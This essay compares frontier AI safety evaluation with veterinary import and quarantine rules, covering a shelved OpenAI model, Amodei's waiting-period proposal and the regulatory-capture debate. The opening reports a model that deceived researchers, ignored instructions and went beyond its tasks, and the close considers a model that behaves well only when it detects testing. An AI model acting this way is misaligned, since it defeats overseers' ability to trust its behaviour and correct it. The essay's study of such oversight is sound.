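OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

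In trade terms, the exporter's own vets found the infection and stopped the shipment. This counts in OpenAI's favour because it at least shows that the company's tests can find a problem, just as reporting an outbreak shows that a country's surveillance can find one. If a developer never rejects a model, outsiders can't tell whether its models are all safe or its tests are weak.

But a single rejection is weak evidence of how many unsafe models a developer's tests miss. Suppose two of its ten models are unsafe. If the tests have a 50% chance of catching each unsafe model, there is a 50% chance that they reject exactly one of the two. If they have a 90% chance of catching each, there is an 18% chance that they reject exactly one and an 81% chance that they reject both. A developer whose tests miss half the unsafe models could well report one rejection. To estimate the miss rate, somebody outside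 the company would have to examine the models that passed.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar argument about his own company's reports on its models. The reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Amodei, quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI developers to slow down and backed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee.

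Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. In October it agreed to an independent assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed in November that the law should require such arrangements of every frontier developer. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and embedded evaluators would check whether safeguards work as described. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. A developer would have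 to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days" before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

This outline is closer to import practice than anything developers do now, most importantly because a government would decide who may test the models. An importing country would be unlikely to let the exporter choose who evaluates the exporter's veterinary services. When a developer picks its own evaluator and can end the arrangement, the evaluator has a reason to be lenient.

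Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, but considers the plan too weak. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and seek an international agreement, and expects decisions to block a model to remain contested because the science of risk assessment is so immature. That last point is hard to dispute. Import decisions are still contested after decades of practice, but officials can at least refer to a method that both sides have accepted.

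### The charge of regulatory capture

VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for strict limits on the same day. White House adviser David Sacks calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the column, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that Sacks had earlier said that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" and that safety was up to the developers.

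The suspicion is reasonable in principle, because established producers often gain from health rules that keep others out. Canada suspected Australia's ban on Canadian salmon for this reason. Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators and writes long risk reports, so a law that required both would cost it less than a rival that does neither. Agreement among several large developers doesn't remove the suspicion, because they could all gain at the expense of smaller ones.

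However, parts of the plan do not fit the charge well. The waiting period would apply only to models that advance well beyond earlier ones, so it would mostly slow the leading companies, including Anthropic, and a small company with an ordinary model would not have to wait. The cost of outside testing is a more plausible barrier, and a government could lower it by paying for the tests or exempting models clearly behind the frontier.

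Under trade law, a suspect rule can be tested by whether a milder measure would give the same protection. This is better than trusting or rejecting whoever proposed the rule. A rival that objected to a 90-day wait could be asked to show that 30 days of outside testing would find as many problems. Sacks's preference for leaving safety to developers would have to pass the same test. It amounts to an importing country accepting the exporter's certificate without evaluating the exporter.

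### Fourteen days or ninety

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait than the one Amodei recommends. As an experiment, it will not use a new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities for 14 days after training. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the plan to a driver in thick fog near a cliff slowing from 90 to 85 km/h.

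Foot-and-mouth disease takes about fourteen days to show, but Anthropic's fourteen-day figure doesn't come from observing how long problems in AI models take to appear. Amodei's main aim is to limit how quickly AI can speed up its own development, whereas quarantine exists to reveal an infection, so the two call for different evidence.

Staff continue their research with the previous model during a wait, so how much the wait slows development depends on how much faster research would go with the new model. A 60-day wait sets the developer back by about six days' worth of work if the new model would speed up research by 10%, and by 60 days' worth if it would double the speed.

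Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait for each new model would delay superintelligence by only about four months in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland estimates that 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two". If the delay kept growing at the rate Gould and Bostock's two results imply, gaining one year would take a wait of about six months for each model.

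A developer could also avoid the rule by releasing a series of small improvements. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 in October, so new versions may arrive before a 60-day wait ends. If each version is only slightly better than the last, none may count as having "significantly greater capabilities". An agency could prevent this by comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait.

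To find problems, a developer needs a record of how long they took to surface in earlier models. The record should count uses as well as days, because a short wait with heavy testing can reveal more than a long wait with little use. Suppose a serious fault shows up once in 100,000 uses. If testers and staff use the model 10,000 times a day, they have a 75% chance of seeing the fault within 14 days. At 1,000 uses a day, the chance is 13% after 14 days and 59% after 90.

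An agency could turn this into a condition for ending the wait. If a model goes through 300,000 varied and realistic uses without a serious fault, there is about 95% confidence that the true rate of serious faults is below 1 in 100,000. A fault would restart the count once the developer had fixed it, much as a sick animal can extend the quarantine of a whole group. The wait would need to last at least as long as outside testing, which the Frontier Model Forum's figures suggest takes a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold and longer if testers find something. Fourteen days therefore looks tight for finding problems, even if everything goes well.

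The count would still be misleading if the model behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested. Such a model would be like a silent carrier, and neither 14 nor 90 days of observation would expose it.
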